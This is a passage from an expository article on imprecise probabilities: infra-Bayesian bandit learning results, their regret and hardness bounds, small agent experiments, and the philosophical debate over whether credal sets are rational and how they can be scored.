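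S, which is at most 1, measures the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the boundary of the possible outcomes. The angle matters because it affects whether a small error about the hypothesis can cause a much larger error about the worst case. For example, suppose the possible outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and a hypothesis confines the expected outcome to a straight line across it. If the line passes 0.99 from the centre, the part inside the disc extends 0.14 on either side of its midpoint. Moving the line outward by 0.01 shrinks that part to a single point. Kosoy proves that any bound of this form must depend on R, S and D_Z in some way. In some problems where the best arm is clearly separated from the rest, the regret grows only logarithmically with N.

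Hypotheses stated as equations are much easier to learn than hypotheses stated as inequalities. Kosoy gives a family of problems in which each hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that the expected outcome lies on one side of a boundary. In D dimensions, regret over N rounds must then grow at least as fast as N^((D − 3)/(D − 1)). Ignoring constant factors, for D = 11 this is N^0.8, or about 63,000 after a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √N. This is a serious restriction because people often state what they know as inequalities, for example that an urn has between 15 and 45 black balls.

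### A general test for learnability

Appel and Kosoy look for a condition that determines whether any given class of hypotheses is learnable. They adapt the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues developed for exact hypotheses. A good learner should either earn close to the best guaranteed reward or obtain evidence that distinguishes between hypotheses. The coefficient measures how much regret the learner may have to accept while its observations still fit hypotheses with different best actions.

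When each hypothesis is a single distribution, two hypotheses are hard to tell apart if their distributions are close. When hypotheses are sets, the difficulty can depend on which one is true. An urn with 30 balls of each colour provides no evidence against the vaguer hypothesis that an organiser can vary the mixture, because the organiser could choose equal numbers every time. But if the organiser puts in 60 black balls every time, the learner can soon reject the hypothesis of equal numbers. Appel and Kosoy therefore define the distance from one set to another as the largest distance from any distribution in the first set to the nearest one in the second. This distance is zero from a set to any larger set that contains it, but usually not in the other direction.

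Appel and Kosoy's learner also makes predictions, by setting the odds in an imaginary betting market with one bettor for each hypothesis. It sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. The bettor for a true hypothesis reliably profits whenever the odds fall outside that hypothesis's credal set. Since this bettor can never own more than the total wealth, the odds can't stay wrong for long. With 1,000 hypotheses, there is a 99% chance that the total squared error (in a standard measure of distance between distributions) is at most ln(200,000), or about 12, however many rounds there are.

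This isn't quite enough, because a prediction can fit a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose the true hypothesis is only that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7. The arm actually gives 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis but overstates the reward every time. Appel and Kosoy limit such overestimates by adding a pessimistic bettor who profits from them.

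They then prove that a class is learnable if its coefficient shrinks fast enough as the learner's predictions improve, provided that the prediction errors grow slowly enough. "Learnable" here means that regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of the error, the class is not learnable. The upper and lower bounds on regret don't match, so the test can show that a class is learnable without giving the best possible rate.

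For Kosoy's linear problems, the new theory reduces the dependence on the number of dimensions from D_Z² to D_Z. It also covers an agent that repeats a task of H steps with S states and A actions, where each action leads to a credal set over next states and rewards. The agent's regret over T attempts is at most about H × √(S³AT), while the best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3). Appel and Kosoy assume that the total reward per attempt is limited, which explains part of the improvement but not the better dependence on T. They don't show that their algorithm can run in a reasonable time.

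### How hard is the computation?

Kosoy and Pathak take up that question for robust bandits. They find an algorithm whose regret grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and which runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time is at most some fixed power of the size of the problem. No algorithm can improve on the √T growth, because robust bandits include ordinary linear bandits, for which √T is already a lower bound.

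The algorithm applies when the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, such as a disc or a solid sphere, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations relating the arm to the expected outcome. It keeps a region of arm-and-outcome pairs it treats as possible. In a first version, it plays one arm for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes, which leaves a random error of about 1/√n. If the average falls outside the region, the algorithm enlarges the region to include it. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by a constant factor, so there are only about log n of them. If the average falls inside, the reward was at most about 1/√n per round below the guarantee. The total regret over T rounds is therefore about n + T/√n, which is about T^(2/3) when n = T^(2/3).

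The region may never cover everything the true hypothesis allows, since the adversary may avoid some outcomes. This does not harm the learner, because those outcomes never occur.

The final version checks the average after every round and ends the block as soon as the evidence justifies an update. This reduces the regret from T^(2/3) to √T, or from about 10,000 to about 1,000 over a million rounds. Kosoy and Pathak proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly on their own, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement when they gave it their notes.

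Choosing the arm is the main computational difficulty. The algorithm must find the arm with the best worst case, which is a maximum over arms of a minimum over outcomes. When the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the algorithm can rewrite the minimum as a maximum and solve a single maximization problem with a small, fixed number of quadratic constraints.

Small changes to this setting make the problem NP-hard, so a polynomial-time learner would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems that most computer scientists think have none. This happens if the arms form a shape with flat faces, such as a high-dimensional cube, or if the equations become slightly more complicated. It also happens if the outcomes form a simplex, the shape made by all the probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes, such as the triangle of distributions over the urn's three colours. Three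 colours cause no difficulty, but the general problem, where the list of outcomes can be long, is NP-hard.

The proof for the simplex uses MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Kosoy and Pathak turn any network into a hypothesis whose best guarantee is proportional to the square root of the largest possible number of links between the groups. Even an agent that already knows the true hypothesis would therefore have to solve MAX-CUT to find its best arm.

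Learning is at least as hard as finding the best arm for a known hypothesis. If we had an efficient learner, we could simulate the game under that hypothesis, give the learner a worst-case outcome every round, and then take the arm it chose in a random round. If the learner has low regret, this arm is probably close to the best. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard, so a faster way to plan would not be enough to make learning easy.

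### Experiments with small agents

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* reported the first experiments with a working infra-Bayesian agent in May 2026. As a check, the experimenters gave the agent a single a-measure instead of a set, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits.

In the next test, each arm paid 1 or 0. The chance of winning was between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second, and it could change every round by an unknown process. The infra-Bayesian agent compared the lower ends of these ranges and always chose the second arm, and it would not have switched however often the first arm paid. The agent had only one hypothesis, so it had nothing to learn, much like an agent with a vacuous set. It has no regret when measured against the best guaranteed value, because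 no agent can guarantee more than 0.4.

The experimenters compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesians who were certain of one corner of the allowed range, such as 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second. Some of these Bayesians chose the first arm and risked a larger loss. At worst, the first arm yields 0.3 when the second would have yielded 0.8, a shortfall of 0.5 per round, while the second arm's largest shortfall is 0.3. But the experimenters acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would have made the same choice as the infra-Bayesian agent, because it would expect 0.5 from the first arm and 0.6 from the second. The test therefore shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the ranges don't supply, but not that a sensible Bayesian would do worse.

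Another experiment used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, transparent box behind. The opaque box holds 10 when filled and the transparent one holds 1, so taking only the opaque box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. The agent chose correctly on both sides of that threshold. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so this experiment also tested how it chooses rather than whether it can learn.

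The agent did have something to learn in the "trap bandit". One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, but not safe ones, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm was which, but treated whether the world was safe or risky as Knightian uncertainty. The Bayesian agents had a prior over both. The table gives the results for agents that always took the option they currently rated highest. Regret is measured against the best policy for someone who knew the true world.

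| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% for risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

These figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe. Each pull then loses 9.6 on average compared with the other arm, so a median of 9.6 means the agent pulled the trapped arm once while finding out which arm was which. The Bayesian with the wrong prior typically pulled it more than 60 times. Thompson sampling, which chooses between the arms more randomly, barely helped this Bayesian, and the median was still 595.2.

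In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's. A regret of 39.6 corresponds to taking the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds and losing 0.4 each time. The agent learned which arm gave the higher reward but then avoided that arm in case it was trapped.

The Bayesian failed in the risky worlds only because its prior was very bad. On the same assumptions, the higher-reward arm is worth 0.7 − 10q to a Bayesian that gives risky worlds a probability of q, and the other arm is worth 0.3. The Bayesian therefore avoids the trap if q is above 4%. A Bayesian that considered safe and risky worlds equally likely would also have been cautious, and would have lost about as much reward in safe worlds as the infra-Bayesian agent did. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need to choose a value for q, but this is an advantage only over Bayesians whose priors greatly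 underestimate the danger.

All these problems have a handful of hypotheses, and nothing the agent does affects its later options. The experimenters note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This is consistent with the √T results, because the experiments measure regret against the best policy for the actual world, while the √T results measure it against the best guarantee. The program doesn't implement Kosoy's algorithm or its successors, so the experiments don't test how well those would work in practice.

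## Is it rational to have beliefs less precise than a single probability distribution?

Many philosophers who favour credal sets say that when the evidence is vague enough, having an exact probability is a mistake, even for an agent with unlimited time and computing power.

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Adam Elga (2010) denies that imprecise beliefs are rational but gives a good example of their appeal. A stranger takes three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. An onlooker has to judge how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Answers of 18%, 54% and 91% all look arbitrary, and more computing power wouldn't help the onlooker choose. Having little evidence isn't enough to make a question this hard. Hardly anyone has evidence about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but a probability of 1/2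 is clearly about right.

The philosopher James Joyce gave a widely quoted version of the argument in 2005. Evidence is specific when it fixes a single probability, but it can also leave a range open. Joyce argued that an agent's belief should be exactly as definite as its evidence. For the urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, the agent should assign a probability of 1/3 to red and a range of 0 to 2/3 to black.

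*The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield 2017) discusses an argument about a "mystery coin", where the agent knows only that the chance of heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. Joyce thinks that someone whose credence in heads is exactly 0.5 treats every other chance in that range as ruled out, although the evidence doesn't rule out any of them.

### A prior over priors

A Bayesian can reply that an agent might assign heads a probability of 0.5 while spreading its confidence over every chance of heads from 0.05 to 0.95. The 0.5 is the average of those chances, weighted by the agent's confidence in each. On this view, a prior over priors expresses the agent's ignorance, so a credal set is unnecessary.

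For a single bet, however, the prior over priors reduces to its average. If the agent gives the weight w_i to the distribution p_i, its expected value for a payoff function f is

the sum of w_i × E_i(f) = E_q(f), where q is the sum of w_i × p_i.

The agent therefore bets as it would if q were its only distribution. The table uses two bets to compare a credal set with three priors over the chance of heads. The first bet pays 1 if one toss lands heads, and the second pays 1 if two tosses match.

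| Opinion about the chance of heads | Value of a bet on heads | Value of a bet that two tosses match |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that it is 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uniform prior from 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.635 |
| Half the weight on 0.05, half on 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.905 |
| Credal set from 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.5 to 0.905 |

On a single toss, all three Bayesians treat the mystery coin like a coin they know to be fair, and would swap a bet on either coin for a bet on the other plus a penny. A maximin agent with the credal set values a bet on the fair coin at 0.5 and a bet on the mystery coin at 0.05. A prior over priors can't produce this difference in treatment, which Ellsberg considered reasonable.

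With two tosses, the three priors do give different probabilities. Peden and colleagues overlook this when they object that a Bayesian who gives heads a probability of 0.5 on each of 1,000 tosses will be almost certain of about 500 heads. That is true if the Bayesian treats the tosses as independent. But with a uniform prior over the coin's bias, every number of heads from 0 to 1,000 is equally probable, and the probability of between 450 and 550 heads is only about 10%.

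A prior over priors can express ignorance about the coin, but only with exact numbers. Someone who couldn't justify 0.5 for one toss will find 0.635 for two matching tosses no easier to justify. Adding another prior, over the possible weights, doesn't help, because it also averages to a single distribution.

### Elga's two bets

Elga objects that imprecise beliefs give no acceptable guidance about how to act. Suppose an agent's probability p for rain tomorrow ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Someone offers the agent Bet A, which loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Right after the agent decides, the same person offers Bet B, which wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The agent knows from the start that both offers are coming, learns nothing about the weather between them, and cares only about money.

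| Bets accepted | Expected gain | Range for p from 0.1 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 15 − 25p | −5 to 12.5 |
| B only | 25p − 10 | −7.5 to 10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

An agent with an exact probability never refuses both bets, since A is worth taking if p is below 0.6 and B is worth taking if p is above 0.4. For the imprecise agent, each bet is good under some distributions and bad under others. Rules such as E-admissibility and maximality therefore allow it to refuse A and then B, which leaves it with nothing when taking both would have guaranteed $5.

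The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* counts it in favour of imprecise probabilities that their betting argument needs weaker assumptions than de Finetti's, because it allows an agent's buying and selling prices to differ. Elga's bets exploit the gap between those prices. The agent passes up a guaranteed gain but loses no money, so this isn't the kind of sure loss that coherent prices prevent.

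Elga considers several repairs. The agent could bet according to the midpoint of its range, 0.45, and so pay up to $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. But if the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45%, it is odd for it to support a price of exactly $45. Alternatively, refusing Bet A could narrow the agent's range to between 0.6 and 0.8, making Bet B attractive. Elga objects that choices would then change beliefs without any new evidence. Someone who put on a rain poncho, for example, would have to become confident that it would rain.

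A more natural repair is to plan over the whole sequence. As a plan, "refuse both" is worse than "accept both" under every distribution, so the agent rules it out at the start and, if it refuses A, must then accept B. Elga replies by comparing a situation in which Sally has already refused Bet A with one in which she was never offered it. Bet B has the same consequences in both, and Sally cares about nothing else, so it is hard to see why she may refuse B only in the second. Elga finds a bare rule against breaking plans no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors, and he has the same objection to judging sequences of choices as rational or irrational in their own right. Defenders of planning reply that agents who keep to their plans satisfy their desires better overall, which is also the argument for keeping to the plan at the urn.

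Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that an imprecise agent can make reasonable sequences of decisions. A weaker assumption would require only that the agent always has a permissible way to avoid a bad sequence, not that every permissible sequence is good. The agent in Elga's example meets this standard, since it may accept both bets. But nothing in its beliefs or its decision rule leads it to do so. If it settled each open choice by tossing a coin, it would refuse both bets a quarter of the time, and it could predict this chance before the first offer. Sarah Moss goes further in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), arguing that choices made over time are evidence for imprecise belief, because our intuitions about them are more complicated than Elga's argument allows.

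Maximin escapes the argument if the agent looks ahead. Elga (2012) concedes this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* and credits Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with the point. If the agent already holds Bet A, its lowest expected value is −5, and adding Bet B turns this into a certain gain of 5. If it has refused A, it will also refuse B, because the lowest expected value of B alone is −7.5. Foreseeing this, the agent accepts A so that it will end up with both. Foresight doesn't rescue Bewley's rule in the same way. Moving from A alone to both bets is an improvement only if p is above 0.4, so an agent that follows Bewley's rule would keep A and decline B. Maximin's drawback, as Elga notes, is that the agent will sometimes pay to avoid information.

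### Exact boundaries

Elga's complaint about the midpoint rule also applies to maximin, though with less force. The maximin agent pays up to exactly $10 for the $100 ticket and won't sell it for less than exactly $80. The gap between these prices reflects the agent's uncertainty, unlike the midpoint rule's single price of $45, but each price is still as precise as any Bayesian's probability.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's *Scoring imprecise credences* illustrates the problem with two people who disagree slightly about the probability of rain. If one says 0.9 and the other 0.901, it seems absurd for either to call the other irrational. Switching to ranges doesn't obviously help, because one person's range may be 0.85 to 0.95 and the other's 0.8499 to 0.95.

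Sometimes the evidence fixes the boundaries. The urn holds between 0 and 60 black balls, and a blood test that can't distinguish group A from group B gives exact limits on how many people have each. The objection matters for cases like the stranger's bag, where Elga's range of 10% to 80% is only an illustration.

Scott Sturgeon has suggested that the boundaries of a credal set should be vague, but this is hard to build into the theory. Suppose an agent can't decide where between 0.08 and 0.12 to put its lower limit on the probability of rain, so it keeps one credal set for each possible limit. Taking the worst case over all of these sets gives the same decisions as a single set with a limit of 0.08, so the boundary becomes sharp again, much as the prior over priors became its average. Giving the distributions different weights would blur the boundary, but then the agent would need exact weights.

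A better defence is that small errors at the edge of a set are less serious than small errors in a single probability. An agent that moves its lower limit from 0.10 to 0.09 withdraws from a few bets and takes on no new ones, whereas an agent that moves its only probability of rain from 0.75 to 0.74 starts to accept bets against rain that it would have refused before. An imprecise agent that is unsure where to put a limit can therefore choose the wider range without claiming anything extra. But a set that is too wide gives little guidance, and an agent that starts with one may never learn from evidence.

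### What a proper scoring rule does

Another test of beliefs is how close they come to the truth. A scoring rule gives a forecast a penalty that depends on the outcome. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is (1 − q)² if a forecaster gives rain a probability of q and it rains, and q² if it stays dry. If the forecaster's real probability is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

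Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when q = p. This makes the rule strictly proper, meaning that forecasters minimise their expected penalty only by reporting what they believe. Someone with a probability of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 0.6 and 0.28 for saying 0.8. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the truth, the same person would expect 0.48 for saying 0.6 and only 0.40 for saying 1, and so would have an incentive to exaggerate.

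De Finetti used such penalties to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. The two Brier penalties add up to 0.52 whether or not it rains, while giving 0.5 to each would make them add up to 0.50. Joyce reinterpreted the penalty as a measure of inaccuracy, or how far a belief is from the truth, and hoped to derive the rules of rational belief from the pursuit of accuracy alone. His support for imprecise belief creates a difficulty for this project.

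### Why accuracy can't favour a range

In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no continuous scoring rule with real-numbered penalties is strictly proper for imprecise forecasts. Schoenfield's related proof is short, and an example shows how it works. Suppose we extend the Brier score to ranges, and the forecast "0.5 to 0.9" gets a penalty of 0.09 if it rains. The exact forecast 0.7 gets the same penalty if it rains, and 0.49 if it stays dry. What penalty should the range get if it stays dry?

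Suppose a range of probabilities gets the same penalty for inaccuracy as an exact probability of 0.7 if the event happens. If the event doesn't happen, 0.7 gets a penalty of 0.49. If the range's penalty in that case is less than 0.49, the range is never worse than 0.7 and sometimes better, so nobody should ever have a probability of 0.7, even for a coin known to land heads 70% of the time. If its penalty is more than 0.49, nobody should ever have the range. Anyone who thinks both beliefs can be rational must therefore set the penalty at exactly 0.49, which makes the range and 0.7 equally accurate whatever happens. The same reasoning works for any penalty from 0 to 1 that the range might get if the event happens, because some exact probability always gets the same penalty.

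Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler report that Joyce, in conversation, responded by denying that a single number can measure the inaccuracy of an imprecise belief. If a proposition is true, a range of 1/3 to 2/3 might have an inaccuracy from 1/9 to 4/9. Schoenfield has a second proof that doesn't assume numerical measures of inaccuracy. For the mystery coin, the range from 0.05 to 0.95 treats heads and tails alike, so it should be as accurate after heads as after tails. The same is true of a probability of 0.5. If the range were more accurate than 0.5 after heads, it would also be more accurate after tails, and then nobody should have a probability of 0.5 even for a fair coin.

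Schoenfield concludes that if evidence ever requires imprecise belief, the reason can't be accuracy. The results also make it hard for someone who cares only about accuracy to allow imprecise belief. If a range of probabilities is never less accurate than 0.5, accuracy can't explain why an agent that knows a coin is fair must assign heads a probability of 0.5.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler ask which assumption an advocate of imprecision should give up. Allowing jumps in the inaccuracy penalty doesn't help, because it would have to jump almost everywhere. Allowing infinite penalties doesn't help either. They recommend dropping the requirement that a rational agent regard its own belief as the only rational one. The agent need only regard it as one of the rational beliefs. They then prove that, under some further conditions, any measure of inaccuracy must score a range exactly as it scores some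 single number in it. For instance, a measure that used the midpoint would treat complete ignorance and an exact 0.5 as equally accurate.

They don't see this as a problem, because they think the reason for imprecision was always the quality of the evidence. In their example, a historian knows that the US president Chester Arthur had mutton-chop whiskers. Someone else believes it only because he thinks every 19th-century president had them. The two beliefs are equally accurate, but the historian's has better support. This is a good answer for anyone who thinks evidence matters in its own right. Joyce can't easily use it, since he holds that we should follow rules of evidence only as a means to accuracy.

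### Scoring forecasts that somebody will use

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, trace the impossibility to indecision. Suppose a scoring rule must make honesty at least as good as any other report under every distribution in the forecaster's set. If a forecaster knows nothing, the set contains every distribution, so the report "anything from 0 to 1" must score at least as well as any other, whatever the outcome. Everyone else can then safely make the same report, unless all reports score the same.

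Their solution rewards the forecaster according to how well the person using the forecast does. Suppose a forecaster thinks the probability of rain is between 0.5 and 0.7. After the forecaster reports a range, the user draws a random weight, averages the two ends of the range with that weight, and acts on the result. If the forecaster resolves its own uncertainty with the same weight, reporting the range honestly is best for every weight the user might draw. Reporting exactly 0.6 would be best only if the weight were 1/2. The forecaster must not know the weight before reporting, because it could then report just the average. This scheme can elicit an honest range, but it doesn't overturn the results about accuracy, since the reward depends on the user's decision and a random draw as well as on the truth.

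According to Singh and colleagues, Jason Konek argued in 2015 that the impossibility reflects something inherent in imprecision. In 2019 he proposed a family of scoring rules based on Hurwicz's weighting of the best and worst cases, so the right score depends on an attitude to uncertainty.

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, score a forecast by the loss of a minimax agent that acts on it. They assume that the data come from a set of distributions, the true set, and judge the forecast by its worst expected loss over that set. Under this score, no forecast does better than the true set, though for some decision problems a single distribution does equally well. For any forecast whose convex hull differs from that of the true set, there is some decision problem in which the true set does strictly better.

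This matters when a forecaster doesn't know who will use the forecast, as the urn shows. If the prizes on the two Ellsberg bets with known odds are cut by a tenth, maximin still recommends both bets, but no single distribution recommends both. So if a different user faces each choice, no single distribution will lead both users to choose the bet with known odds, but the credal set will if they use maximin.

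Forecasters also want to be calibrated, so that their probabilities match how often things happen. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines calibration for ranges by adding up the lower probabilities and the upper probabilities separately. If the forecast for rain is "0.2 to 0.4" on each of 100 days, it should rain on 20 to 40 of them. A forecaster who always says "0 to 1" will always be calibrated in this sense, so this kind of calibration is of little use unless the ranges are also narrow.

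Fröhlich and Williamson use a different test, in which the forecaster insures the user's losses at the price the forecast implies. The forecast is calibrated if the forecaster breaks even in the worst case. They show that a forecast with the best possible score can fail this test because it leads the user to the right actions but underestimates the losses that may follow. A forecaster who uses sets may therefore have to choose between good advice and trustworthy estimates of risk, two aims that agree when the probabilities are exact.

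### Sets as beliefs and sets as tools

Much of this dispute is about whether a credal set correctly describes what a perfectly rational agent believes. Schoenfield doubts that sets describe real states of mind at all, partly because philosophers haven't agreed on how an agent in such a state would act. A person's degree of confidence might instead be indeterminate, which differs from having a definite attitude that corresponds to a set.

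These objections have much less force when the set is a tool for making decisions that hold up even if the details are unknown. Elga says his argument doesn't count against theories like Gilboa and Schmeidler's if we read them as advice for imperfectly rational agents. The boundary of the set can be like an engineer's safety margin, which has to be an exact number but doesn't have to be the only reasonable one. Fröhlich and Williamson go further and use sets where the imprecision isn't in anyone's mind. For example, if each toss uses a different coin, we need a set of biases rather than a single one to describe the whole process.

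Kosoy defends the infra-Bayesian practice of putting a prior on incomplete hypotheses by imagining an ideal exact prior that is too large to compute with. This defence of sets therefore doesn't depend on Joyce's claim that evidence can forbid exact probabilities.

Sets of probabilities are worth using as tools only if they work well, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In the coin-betting tests of Peden and colleagues, no rival did better than the Bayesian with a uniform prior, and their earlier work found the same for agents that used belief functions. But each coin in those tests had a fixed bias, so one of the Bayesian's hypotheses was always true. That isn't true in a bet against an organiser who can refill the urn before every draw.
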